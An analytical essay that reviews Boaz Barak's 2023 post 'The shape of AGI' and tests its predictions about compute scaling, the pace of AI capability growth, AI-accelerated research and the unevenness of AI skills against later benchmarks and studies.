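# Boaz Barak's "The shape of AGI": the 2023 predictions and how they have fared

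## What the post claimed and the calculation behind it

*The shape of AGI: Cartoons and back of envelope* is an essay about what advanced AI systems will be good and bad at. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer science professor, published it on 17 July 2023 on the blog Windows on Theory and the forum LessWrong. He mainly argued that AI systems will be "incomparable" to humans, better at some skills and worse at others, even after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. This will remain true for a long time, in his view, possibly longer than it takes to reach AGI. Barak set aside the questions of when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. He concluded that AI will raise productivity, perhaps radically, without becoming a drop-in replacement for workers, meaning a system that can take over a whole job without anyone reorganising it.

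Barak wrote his doctoral thesis on cryptography, and much of his later work is on computational complexity, the study of how many steps a problem requires. By 2023 he was also working on machine learning, and that year he co-wrote a prize-winning paper on training language models when text is scarce. He started working at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in January 2024, about six months after the post (Barak, *Curriculum Vitae*, 2025). He works on AI safety there and still holds a position at Harvard, where he taught a course on AI safety in autumn 2026. The lecture notes are on the same blog as the 2023 post (Barak, 2026). He made the predictions as an academic, but has since commented on them as an employee of a company with a large stake in whether they are right.

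### AGI, compute and an earlier estimate

A footnote to the post defines AGI as a system that can do most job-related tasks at an above-median level, for most current jobs that people can do remotely. This leaves out physical work and sets the bar at the median worker, well below the expert. Because the definition only requires most tasks, a system could meet it and still fail at a fifth of the tasks in every job. The definition therefore allows for some unevenness after AGI, but Barak's claim about how long the failures would last was a prediction. He described AGI as a process of growing capability rather than something that would arrive on a particular day.

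Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train or run a model. The totals are so large that researchers count them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, using the base-10 logarithm. This logarithm is 2 for a hundred, 3 for a thousand, and 25 for the 10^25 FLOP that Barak assumed was used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time.

The forecasts Barak names at the start of the post have different aims from his own. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated when AGI would arrive by comparing the computation used in training runs with that of a human lifetime (about 10^24 FLOP) and of all of evolution (about 10^41). Tom Davidson simulated the approach to AGI with 16 main parameters and 51 additional ones, and Jacob Steinhardt forecast what language models would look like in 2030. Barak used two sketched graphs and some arithmetic, and gave no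 date.

Barak had done a similar calculation in June 2022, in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*. He asked how large a language model would have to be to work as an above-average employee in many remote jobs, generously assuming that size was all it lacked. His rough answer was 10 to 100 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. GPT-3, the OpenAI model he used as his baseline, had somewhat more than 100 billion. A larger model also needs proportionally more training text, so the cost of training grows with the square of the model's size. Barak put GPT-3's training at $5 million, so a model 100 times as large would cost 10,000 times as much, or $50 billion, and one 1,000 times as large would cost $5 trillion. He doubted that anyone would ever build a system that cost more than $100 billion to train. Running the $50 billion model would cost $100 to $1,000 per hour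 of simulated human work. All these figures assumed 2022 hardware and prices, and Barak took them as a sign that progress would need new ideas as well as scale.

The 2022 post also contains a short version of the later argument. Barak thought that a year after reaching the level of a sixth-grader, a system was more likely to be a virtual seventh-grader than the virtual Einstein he said people often expected. His reason was that performance often rises with the logarithm of a model's size. One of his examples was BIG-bench, a large collection of tests with scores that mostly run from 0 to 100. On one group of its tasks, a simple extrapolation predicted a gain of about 4 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Barak noted that the largest models in that comparison, from Google's PaLM family, were improving faster than that.

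### Two graphs that make a straight line

The first cartoon in the 2023 post shows capability rising with the logarithm of compute. As a formula, with C for compute:

capability = a + b · log₁₀(C)

Here *a* sets where the line starts, and *b* is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. Going from 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP adds *b*, and so does going from 10^24 to 10^25, although the second increase takes ten times as many additional operations.

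The second cartoon shows how much compute a fixed, very large investment (Barak suggests hundreds of billions of dollars) will buy as the years pass. He expected it to grow tenfold every 5 to 10 years. If T is the number of years per tenfold increase and C₀ is the compute available at the start, then after t years:

C = C₀ · 10^(t/T)

Putting the second formula into the first gives:

capability = a + b · log₁₀(C₀) + (b/T) · t

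Only the last term changes with time. Its logarithm cancels the exponential growth of computing, so capability rises in a straight line, by b/T every year. Barak expects AGI because this line has no ceiling and will eventually cross any fixed threshold, but he doesn't expect a sudden leap because the slope is constant.

Barak trusted the second cartoon more than the first. Moore's law, the trend by which computing power at a given price doubles about every two years, gives a tenfold increase in 6.6 years, which he rounded to seven in a reply under the post. His range of 5 to 10 years was also meant to cover better algorithms, which raise a model's "effective compute" by letting it reach the same performance with fewer operations. Moore's law alone already falls near the middle of that range, so he left little room for them. He called the quantitative form of the first cartoon "very uncertain".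 Nobody knew how much compute AGI requires, a shortage of training data might flatten the line, and AI that helps to design better AI might bend it upwards. The straight line was his baseline between those two possibilities. He knew that single skills sometimes appear abruptly as models grow, but expected the jumps to average out across the many skills in a job.

### What a hundredfold increase bought

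For evidence on how much one stretch of the line is worth, Barak turned to two OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 powered the original ChatGPT, and GPT-4 followed it in March 2023. Barak put their training compute at about 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, a ratio of 100. He took most of the scores from Achiam, Adler and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI's own account of the model, and added a small test in which both models had to solve random systems of one to four linear equations. Some of the published scores:

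| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| GSM-8K (school mathematics word problems) | 57.1% | 92.0% |
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| WinoGrande (common-sense sentence puzzles) | 81.6% | 87.5% |
| Uniform Bar Exam (out of 400) | 213 | 298 |
| SAT mathematics (out of 800) | 590 | 700 |
| AP Calculus BC (grades 1 to 5) | 1 | 4 |
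| AP English Literature (grades 1 to 5) | 2 | 2 |
| GRE writing (out of 6) | 4 | 4 |

GPT-4 was clearly better than GPT-3.5, but the gain varied greatly from test to test. The two models tied on several exams, and GPT-3.5 scored slightly higher on the AMC 10, a school mathematics competition. Barak judged GPT-4 to be better in the way a college student is better than a high-school student, a far smaller gap than the one between a human and a chimpanzee.

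That verdict is reasonable, though it depends on how one reads the scores. The rise on MMLU from 70.0% to 86.4% looks modest in percentage points, but GPT-4 made fewer than half as many errors. On GSM-8K it made fewer than a fifth as many, although that comparison somewhat favors GPT-4 because OpenAI had included part of the test's practice set in the model's training data and prompted it to reason step by step. Scores capped at 100% cannot keep rising in a straight line, and capability has no natural unit as temperature does. The formula needs a scale on which equal gains are equally valuable, and Barak's comparison with school grades is a rough substitute for one.

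Percentiles have problems too. Achiam and colleagues placed GPT-4's bar exam score around the 90th percentile and GPT-3.5's around the 10th, which would be a startling jump for a "college student" step. But *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a paper on training models for legal questions, reports a reanalysis by Martinez that put GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of July test-takers, and at the 15th percentile of qualified attorneys on the written parts. These results fit Barak's picture of uneven ability better than the original number did.

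The hundredfold ratio is also less well supported than it looks. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's training compute, so every figure is an outside estimate. Barak's figure for GPT-4 holds up to within a factor of about two. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources used to build AI models, estimates that Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3 Opus took 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. It describes this as similar to GPT-4's training compute but marks the estimate as low-precision. Barak's other figure, 10^23, looks more like a rounded figure for GPT-3, for which *GPT-4 Predictions* cites 3.14 × 10^23 from Epoch AI's data. Dividing the Claude 3 Opus estimate by this one gives a ratio of about 50. GPT-3.5 came later and probably took at least as much compute as GPT-3, in which case the true ratio is smaller still.

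By Barak's figure, the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, here called one step, took a hundredfold increase in compute. Each tenfold increase is therefore worth half a step. The base-10 logarithm of 2 is 0.30, so a doubling is worth 0.15 of a step and a fourfold increase 0.30. This is why Barak did not expect a model two or four times the size of a novice-level one to be superhuman. If a fixed budget buys ten times the compute every 5 to 10 years, one step takes 10 to 20 years.

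With a ratio of 50, each doubling of compute gives 0.18 of a step, and the wait falls to between 8.5 and 17 years. If GPT-3.5 used so much compute that the ratio was only ten, each doubling gives 0.30 of a step and the wait is 5 to 10 years. So any error in the ratio makes the calculated wait too long. But the calculation also credits all of GPT-4's improvement to raw compute, when some presumably came from better data and methods, and correcting for that would lengthen the wait. With either correction, improvement still grows with the logarithm of compute. The assumption of constant spending matters far more. A company that spends ten times as much on its next model gets half a step without waiting for cheaper chips, and the pace since 2023 has depended heavily on such increases.

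### The case from chess and Go

Barak argued against the view that AI will advance in intellectual work generally as it did in board games. Once chess and Go programs were reasonably good, they soon surpassed every human player, and a human adviser can no longer improve their moves. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero started from random play and overtook the strongest existing chess program after about four hours of training. If other intellectual work follows this pattern, an AI that does a job at novice level is a few years from doing it better than anyone, and firms will need mixed teams of people and machines only briefly.

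Logarithmic growth alone does not rule this out, because the outcome also depends on how wide the human range is. Suppose one step separates the high-school student from the college student, and two more separate the college student from the leading specialist. Those three steps are six orders of magnitude, or 30 to 60 years at constant spending. With budgets and algorithms both improving quickly, the same six orders might take ten years, and the "extended period" in which people and AI complement each other would be short.

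So Barak's argument depends heavily on his second reason. A chess player has a rating, a single number that predicts who will win. Barak argued that no such number exists for general intelligence, or even for the intelligence that one job requires. A model with "50% human performance" has some skills already above the human level and others far below it, and more compute improves some skills more than others. The model may therefore be superhuman at half of a job while still failing at the rest.

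The other half of the opposing view is self-improvement, an idea much older than language models. In the 2022 post Barak quoted a prediction attributed in 1970 to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that by the end of that decade a machine would match the average human, then educate itself and reach genius level within months. In the modern version, AI systems will do AI research and produce better systems, which will speed up the research again. Barak accepted that AI would help with research, and expected this to make effective compute grow faster. In the formula, that means a smaller T and a steeper line that is still straight. He expected the line to stay straight because easy optimisations run out and because intelligence may require a large amount of computation, however clever the design.

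Barak is right about the shape if T falls once, say from seven years to two, and then stays there. If each gain in capability shortens T further, the line curves upwards. If the yearly gain is proportional to the capability already reached, for example, capability grows exponentially over time, even though it still grows only logarithmically with compute. The logarithmic relation therefore does much less to rule out a runaway process than it first seems to. Barak's case against one depends on research getting harder about as fast as AI gets better at it, which he assumed as a baseline and did not try to prove.

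A commenter on the blog attacked the extrapolation. In 2021 Steinhardt's research group had tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and none of the models reached 7%. The group estimated that a score of 40% would take 10^35 parameters unless algorithms improved. Two years later GPT-4 scored 73% by reasoning step by step, running code and checking its own answers. Barak replied that such techniques raise the trend's slope without changing its shape, and that the trend needs a constant supply of them to continue. That is a fair defence of the straight line over the long run, but with it Barak concedes the commenter's practical point, because a forecast for a particular skill that counts only compute can be wrong by more than twenty orders of magnitude.

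One version of the fast view accepts unevenness. *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a later discussion among people who follow these forecasts, draws it from *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates software engineering in early 2027. It holds that language models only need to keep improving at the few skills that drive AI research, because once those are strong enough, the resulting systems can fix the remaining weaknesses. Barak's evidence of lopsided exam results does not count against this argument, which already assumes a lopsided model. To rebut it, he would need to show that AI research itself requires too many different skills for such a model to take it over.

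He made a similar point in the LessWrong discussion, writing that 25 years of experience had convinced him that researchers cannot be ranked on a single scale. He also conceded that readers who expect exponential self-improvement could take his argument as applying until that begins. Another commenter objected that the post gave no reason why AI systems would not eventually become drop-in replacements, and thought they probably would by the end of the 2020s.

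The post otherwise drew modest interest. LessWrong users vote each year on which older posts have lasting value. According to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, published in February 2025, they nominated 662 of the 6,264 posts from 2023. Barak's was among them and finished 195th of the 214 in the published ranking, while a post on Davidson's compute-based model came 12th. The only reviewer of Barak's post, writing under *The shape of AGI*, praised its clear account of how a model can be superhuman at some tasks and hopeless at others, and asked whether AI would always struggle with some tasks.

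Barak and his opponents agree that AI will eventually become very capable, but they disagree about the pace. Barak expects steady gains from each tenfold increase in compute, while his opponents expect the gains to accelerate. They also disagree about whether AI systems' weak skills will stay weak long after their strong ones have passed the human level. Barak thought firms would have to rebuild jobs slowly around what AI does well, with people still in them, while the chess and Go view implies that AI will soon do the jobs as they stand.

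## How fast capabilities have grown with compute

Barak's two cartoons contain independent predictions. The slope prediction is that effective compute grows tenfold every 5 to 10 years for a fixed investment. The shape prediction is that capability rises steadily with each tenfold increase, with no sudden leap. Barak got the slope badly wrong, while the shape has held up better, though partly because it is hard to say what would count against it.

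### The slope

Tenfold growth in 5 to 10 years is growth of 26% to 58% a year. Algorithms alone have improved much faster. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed many benchmarks on a single numerical scale to compare models that had not been tested on the same benchmarks. Using this scale, they estimated that better methods cut the compute required for a given level of performance about sixfold a year. That is 0.78 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of ten in 1.3 years, without better chips or a bigger budget. Moore's law adds another 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, which shortens the time to about 13 months.

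Other estimates are lower. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs 3.7 times, which together make a factor of 44 in six years, or 1.9 a year. The experiment covered only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and left out reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for successful answers and that has driven much of the recent progress. Yet even 1.9 a year, combined with Moore's law, gives a tenfold increase in under two and a half years. Barak's fastest case, a tenfold increase in five years, would hold only if algorithms improved by no more than about 12% a year. He had reason to expect faster progress even in 2023, because *Algorithmic progress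 in language models* (2024) describes earlier research, across many areas of computing, in which better algorithms often had the effect of doubling the available compute every one to two years.

The sixfold figure probably overstates what a company with a fixed budget would have gained. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements do little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a technique makes training only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A company that never increased its spending would miss part of that benefit.

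In November 2025, in *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, Barak cited an Epoch AI estimate that the compute used to train leading models was doubling every six months, or growing fourfold a year. Moore's law accounts for only a 1.4-fold increase a year, so most of the growth came from spending more on hardware. Combined with a sixfold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, this means effective compute grew 24-fold a year, or a hundredfold in about a year and a half. Barak's 2023 figures implied that a hundredfold increase would take 10 to 20 years.

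Anthropic's recent disclosures suggest that raw compute accounted for the smaller part of this growth, at least for its own models. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated recent capability gains. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The Chinese technology site 机器之心 reported a similar statement by Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). McCandlish added that these included models that advanced the frontier, and that many used far less compute than that.

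Barak put GPT-4 at about 10^25 FLOP, so these models used less than ten times as much compute. By his arithmetic, that should have produced an improvement less than half as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Yet they can do software tasks that take a skilled person a day, which were far beyond GPT-4, so nearly all of the difference must have come from something other than the size of the training run. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, which is another reason to doubt that progress would have been as fast with a fixed amount of compute.

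### Averages, chains and surges

Barak expected smooth growth because a job combines many skills. Suppose a job needs five skills, and performance on each follows a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve), rising from 0 to 1 over about one order of magnitude of compute. If the midpoints of the curves are one order of magnitude apart, roughly one skill is improving at any time. Each skill makes up a fifth of the average, so average performance rises by only about 0.2 per order of magnitude and takes about five orders to go from 0 to 1.

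This works only if the midpoints are spread out. If all five skills depend on the same missing ability, such as noticing one's own mistakes, they will rise together and the average will be as steep as any one of them. In a job where every step has to succeed, the probabilities multiply instead of averaging, so a gain that looks small on a test of single steps can greatly improve the chance of finishing the job. If a job has ten independent steps, raising the success rate of each from 90% to 99% raises the chance that all ten succeed from about 35% to about 90%.

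The best-known evidence of such surges comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR defines each task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. A model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve to the model's success rate by task length, and the model's time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and a model usually finishes them several times faster than a person.

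Horizons have grown from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The doubling time has fallen from about seven months to about four. Even Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR and whose AGI forecast Barak cited in 2023, was too cautious. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she recalls predicting in January a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks.

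The 12-hour figure is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The January 2026 revision of the test had 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, but METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the rest. Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model from the spring, reached at least 16 hours, the point at which METR considers its measurements unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the evidence with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that calls for judgment.

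The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for errors in the human task times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested whether ordinary work shows the same surges. MIT FutureTech announced the results in April (*New MIT research overturns prior view*, 2026), and a July version of the paper gives the details. The researchers selected the 6,648 tasks in the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupational tasks on which a language model could save at least a tenth of the time, and used 12,078 concrete examples of them. Five of 41 models attempted each example, and people with experience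 of the job rated the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 meant that a manager could use the answer without edits.

Models reached that standard 60% of the time, and the success rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower on tasks ten times as long. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the leading models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from 60% to 70%. If the trend continues, models will succeed on 88% to 97% of the tasks by 2030, which Mertens and colleagues regard as a fast scenario. They call this pattern a rising tide, in contrast to a wave that crashes over one group of tasks at a time.

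This is good evidence for the shape Barak described, but the sample favors language models. The screening removed tasks where they are of little help, and a single written answer does not test whether a model can sustain a long project. The raters also estimated the task lengths themselves, and random errors in those estimates would make the success curve look flatter than it is.

The same data implies that the length of task a model can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, faster than in METR's tests. Because success hardly falls as tasks get longer, a small rise in success rates across all lengths greatly increases the length a model can handle at any fixed success rate. A doubling every 2.7 months makes tasks about 22 times as long in a year, but the same progress raises the success rate at a given length by only 8 or 9 percentage points.

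### The choice of unit

In his 2025 post, Barak assumed for simplicity that the time horizon, like compute, doubles every six months, so both increase a hundredfold over 3.3 years. Measured by the length of tasks, 100 times the compute therefore came with a model 100 times better, contrary to a section heading in his 2023 argument, "100 times larger is not 100 times better".

Barak can keep his straight line by measuring capability as the logarithm of the horizon. He more or less does this in the 2025 post, where he compares this measure to a chess rating. A model has a 50% chance of "beating" a task with the same rating as its own, and each tenfold increase in compute adds a fixed number of rating points. But employers pay for hours of work, so an AI system that can take on a two-week project instead of a one-day task is a bigger improvement to them than a modest rise in rating suggests.

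Neither version shows the effect of compute alone, since algorithms, data, staff and investment also grew. If effective compute rose 24-fold a year while horizons rose fourfold, a hundredfold increase in effective compute corresponds to only about a sevenfold increase in horizons. This rough figure is much closer to the diminishing returns Barak had in mind.

Even on a logarithmic scale, equal increases in the time horizon do not reflect equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for an AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may explain why the horizon in Anthropic's list grew more than twentyfold in the first year but eightfold in the second, since much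 of the first year's growth was in the 2-to-30-minute range.

Horizons measured on tests may not carry over to real work. Barak thought messy real-world tasks impose a fixed penalty that lowers the horizon without slowing its growth. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disagrees. Using data that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI, he compared the length of task that models complete 80% of the time with the length implied by extrapolating METR's results. For September, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, 133 times his central estimate of about 12 minutes for OpenAI. He also found that the gap widened between June and October, which would mean that messiness slows the horizon's growth too. A few months of data compared with an extrapolation instead of a measurement can't settle whether it does, though the size of the gap is harder to dismiss.

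### Could anything refute the straight line?

The commenter who raised the MATH benchmark in 2023 argued that larger models get better at reasoning in steps, using tools and checking their own answers. In this view, the gains compound because these skills make the model better at everything else. Barak replied that neural networks are a terrible design for arithmetic because they need trillions of operations to multiply three-digit numbers and often still get the answer wrong. People are bad at arithmetic too, which is why they invented calculators. He counted further inventions of this kind towards the slope.

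This reply can explain away almost any surprise. If progress speeds up, one can say the slope was higher than expected, and if it speeds up again, that the slope has risen again. But a line whose slope keeps rising is a curve. Barak's claim is meaningful only if someone fixes the unit and the slope in advance and then checks later models against them.

Epoch AI did something close to this in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), fitting straight and curved trends to four measures of capability and testing how well each trend predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change on its main index to April 2024, after which the best score grew almost twice as fast. This counts against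 a single straight line through the whole period but is compatible with two straight lines joined at a bend. In his reply, Barak predicts such a bend when a new technique arrives.

A sudden leap would be stronger evidence against him, and the nearest candidate is Mythos Preview. It scored 5.8 points above the trend on Anthropic's capability index, which had been rising by 13.6 points a year, so it was about five months ahead of that trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the release, gives a similar estimate in its title. Five or six months is a large jump for one model, but far smaller than the leap from novice to superhuman that Barak was arguing against.

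### AI that speeds up AI research

Barak's 2023 baseline of a steeper but still straight line holds only if AI's help with AI research levels off from one model generation to the next.

Anthropic has published the most evidence that research is speeding up. Its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, calculated in a July 2026 note that eight times the code implies more than twice the research output under standard economic models, if the code is as good as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. By August, Claude was leading 26% of the company's research and development work, up from under 1% in February, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

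According to Newsroom America's summary, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that AI might be doubling the speed of progress at the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), an anonymous forum user redrew one of the published graphs and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fitted it quite well.

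METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives more direct evidence on whether the line bends. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. If the same speed-up occurred across all research, and again with the next model, Barak's baseline would be wrong. But this was a small pilot with one well-defined task, the kind at which AI is best. Before the release of the still newer Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

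The other companies' evidence is mixed. OpenAI reported that its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October, twice the share in March. Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its own progress that month, even though AI wrote most of its production code, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). A few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains. Faster research also needs more compute for experiments, which could slow the acceleration at all three companies.

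Barak's views have changed considerably. In January 2025, a year after joining OpenAI, he wrote in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* that AI would reach "AGI level" in technical capability within two to four years. He still expected no distinct moment of arrival, and thought people might recognise AGI only in retrospect, as they do recessions. His 2023 slope is too shallow to support that forecast from the models of the time. Over two to four years, it gives an improvement of between 0.2 and 0.8 of an order of magnitude, at most two-fifths of the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

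By November 2025 he had also stopped treating a straight line as the default under self-improvement. He said nobody knew whether self-improvement would lead to a runaway process, a steeper slope or a one-time boost, or would only sustain the current trend. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026), he wrote that capabilities were still improving exponentially and that, "if you squint", the curve might recently have begun to bend upward as AI sped up its own development.

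## Whether AI skills have stayed uneven

Faster growth raises a model's average ability, but Barak's second argument was about how much its skills vary around that average. In *The shape of AGI* he wrote that AI systems are not "silicon humans". Companies train language models on far more text than anyone could read, to encode the knowledge of humanity rather than simulate one person. There is therefore no reason to expect a model that does as well as a college student on average to match one on each skill. He therefore expected a model with "50% human performance" to have a mixture of strong and weak skills.

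Barak drew the idea as a pair of cartoon histograms. The horizontal axis shows levels of performance, from student to professional to expert. The vertical axis is unlabelled, but Barak told a reader that it shows the probability that the model does a task at that level. In the "naive scenario", a model performs like a student, and its successors perform like a professional and then an expert. In the "actual performance" version, each model works at very different levels on different tasks, even within one field. Barak's only evidence was the uneven exam results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and one example, and he did not plot the curves from data.

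Barak's example was GPT-4, which he said scored above the median in 20 AP exams (taken by American high-school students for college credit) yet played tic-tac-toe so badly that it could not tell when it had lost. Very few people, he wrote, could combine such exam scores with such poor play. Anthropic's Claude 2 did worse at the game, declaring a draw after it had lost. Barak overstated GPT-4's exam results a little, since it got only 2 out of 5 in English Literature, but the contrast is real.

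The evidence supports the claim that models have odd gaps better than it supports the stronger claim that some of the gaps that matter for work stay open as models improve. Barak expected some of these "kinks" to go away in time, but he thought the underlying difference between models and people would persist. He hardly said which skills would lag, though he hypothesized that AI's advantage would not be in strategic leadership. Fixing a particular kink therefore can't refute his prediction, and finding a new one is only weak evidence for it.

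### Tic-tac-toe then and now

Two years after the post, reasoning models still made mistakes at tic-tac-toe. *TTT-Bench* (Mishra, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has 412 questions that each describe a position and ask for the next move. The right answer wins immediately, blocks the opponent's win, or creates two threats that the opponent can't both stop. On ordinary tic-tac-toe, OpenAI's o3-mini chose correctly 79.6% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 88.9%. On an unfamiliar variant, in which players put stickers on the corners of two joined cubes and try to fill a plane, the scores fell to 52.2% and 58.9%. Both models score 97.3% on MATH 500, a set of high-school mathematics problems.

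Mishra and colleagues describe all their games as effortless for people. That is easier to believe of the flat grid than of the cubes, especially when the cubes are given as a paragraph of letters with no picture. The ordinary game on the flat grid is the fairer test, and on it a model that rarely fails at school mathematics missed one move in five or one in nine.

By 2026 the weakness at tic-tac-toe had nearly gone. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) had models each play 100 games against a program that never makes a mistake, so a draw was the best possible result. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro drew all 100, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 drew 96 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 drew 91. Small, cheap models were still unreliable. GPT-5 nano, for example, lost 22 games and forfeited two with illegal moves.

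Memorised games don't seem to explain the improvement. Rada and Lisý also disguised tic-tac-toe as a game where players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is equivalent to tic-tac-toe because the winning triples are the rows, columns and diagonals of a 3×3 magic square. Gemini 3.1 Pro played this and the other disguised versions perfectly too.

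The same three leading models then failed at Connect Four. Each played ten games against a search program that judges its moves by simulating 5,000 random continuations, and none of them won a game. They lasted 10.3 moves on average, about half as long as a perfect player would. This is striking for models that can do competition mathematics, but it doesn't put them below the human level, because the search program would beat many casual players too. Stronger models have also come out since. So the failure Barak picked lasted about three years, but the models tested still failed at a slightly harder board game.

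### Calculations, research projects and code

AI's greatest successes are now far above anything in the 2023 post. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents have solved important open problems in mathematics, sometimes when prompted by people with no formal training in the subject. One is the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize and concerns whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's proof of September 2026 shows that they can. Another is a long-standing conjecture about percolation, the study of how connected clusters form when links in a grid are randomly kept or deleted. The proof shows that, in two or more dimensions, there is no infinite cluster exactly at the threshold where one becomes possible.

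Chandra and colleagues tested AI models on 50 unpublished physics research calculations collected from specialists. Each would take a world expert about a day or less. Working alone with web search and the ability to run code, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost under $3. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46. Several of Astra's answers looked wrong until the specialists found errors in their own solutions. Without web access, Astra still got 46, though many of the problems depend on formulas from particular papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorised much of the literature, which is what Barak meant by a system that retains more than any person sees.

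They call these "turn-the-crank" problems, because someone has already chosen the question and the method is known. In their experience, agents are poor at the steps that come before. When a problem is too hard, a good physicist looks for an easier one that is still interesting, and agents don't do this well. When asked for new problems, agents dwell on details that people find dull. They say they can't quantify any of this and that other researchers may have had different experiences.

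*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on tasks drawn from 56 research projects, each written by a physicist who did the original work. The agent gets a short brief like one from a supervisor, and has to read the literature, choose a method, carry out the research and write a paper. To pass, its numerical results must be correct and its paper must meet every requirement that the task's author considers essential. Opus 5.5 did best of the 22 models, passing 27.4% of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra, whose score on calculations was nearly perfect, passed 23.2%.

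Physicists then read all 168 attempts from a run of Astra at a slightly lower effort setting. Astra seldom failed for lack of physics knowledge. Its reasoning was not rigorous enough in 48% of the failed attempts, its physical intuition was poor in 34%, and it used the literature poorly in 27%, with some attempts showing more than one of these faults. In a typical lapse, Astra checked a result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption. The physicists also found that nine attempts had been wrongly marked as failures, and correcting these raised the run's pass rate from 14.9% to 20.2%.

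The agents' failures in the physics tests were concentrated in judgment and self-checking, which points to a real difference in skills. Task length could explain some of the contrast between the two tests, since any worker does better on short tasks than on long ones. The calculations take an expert a day, while the projects took at least two weeks of effort and often months, and the agents had ten hours. But if length were the only cause, the failures should be spread over all kinds of error, including physics mistakes.

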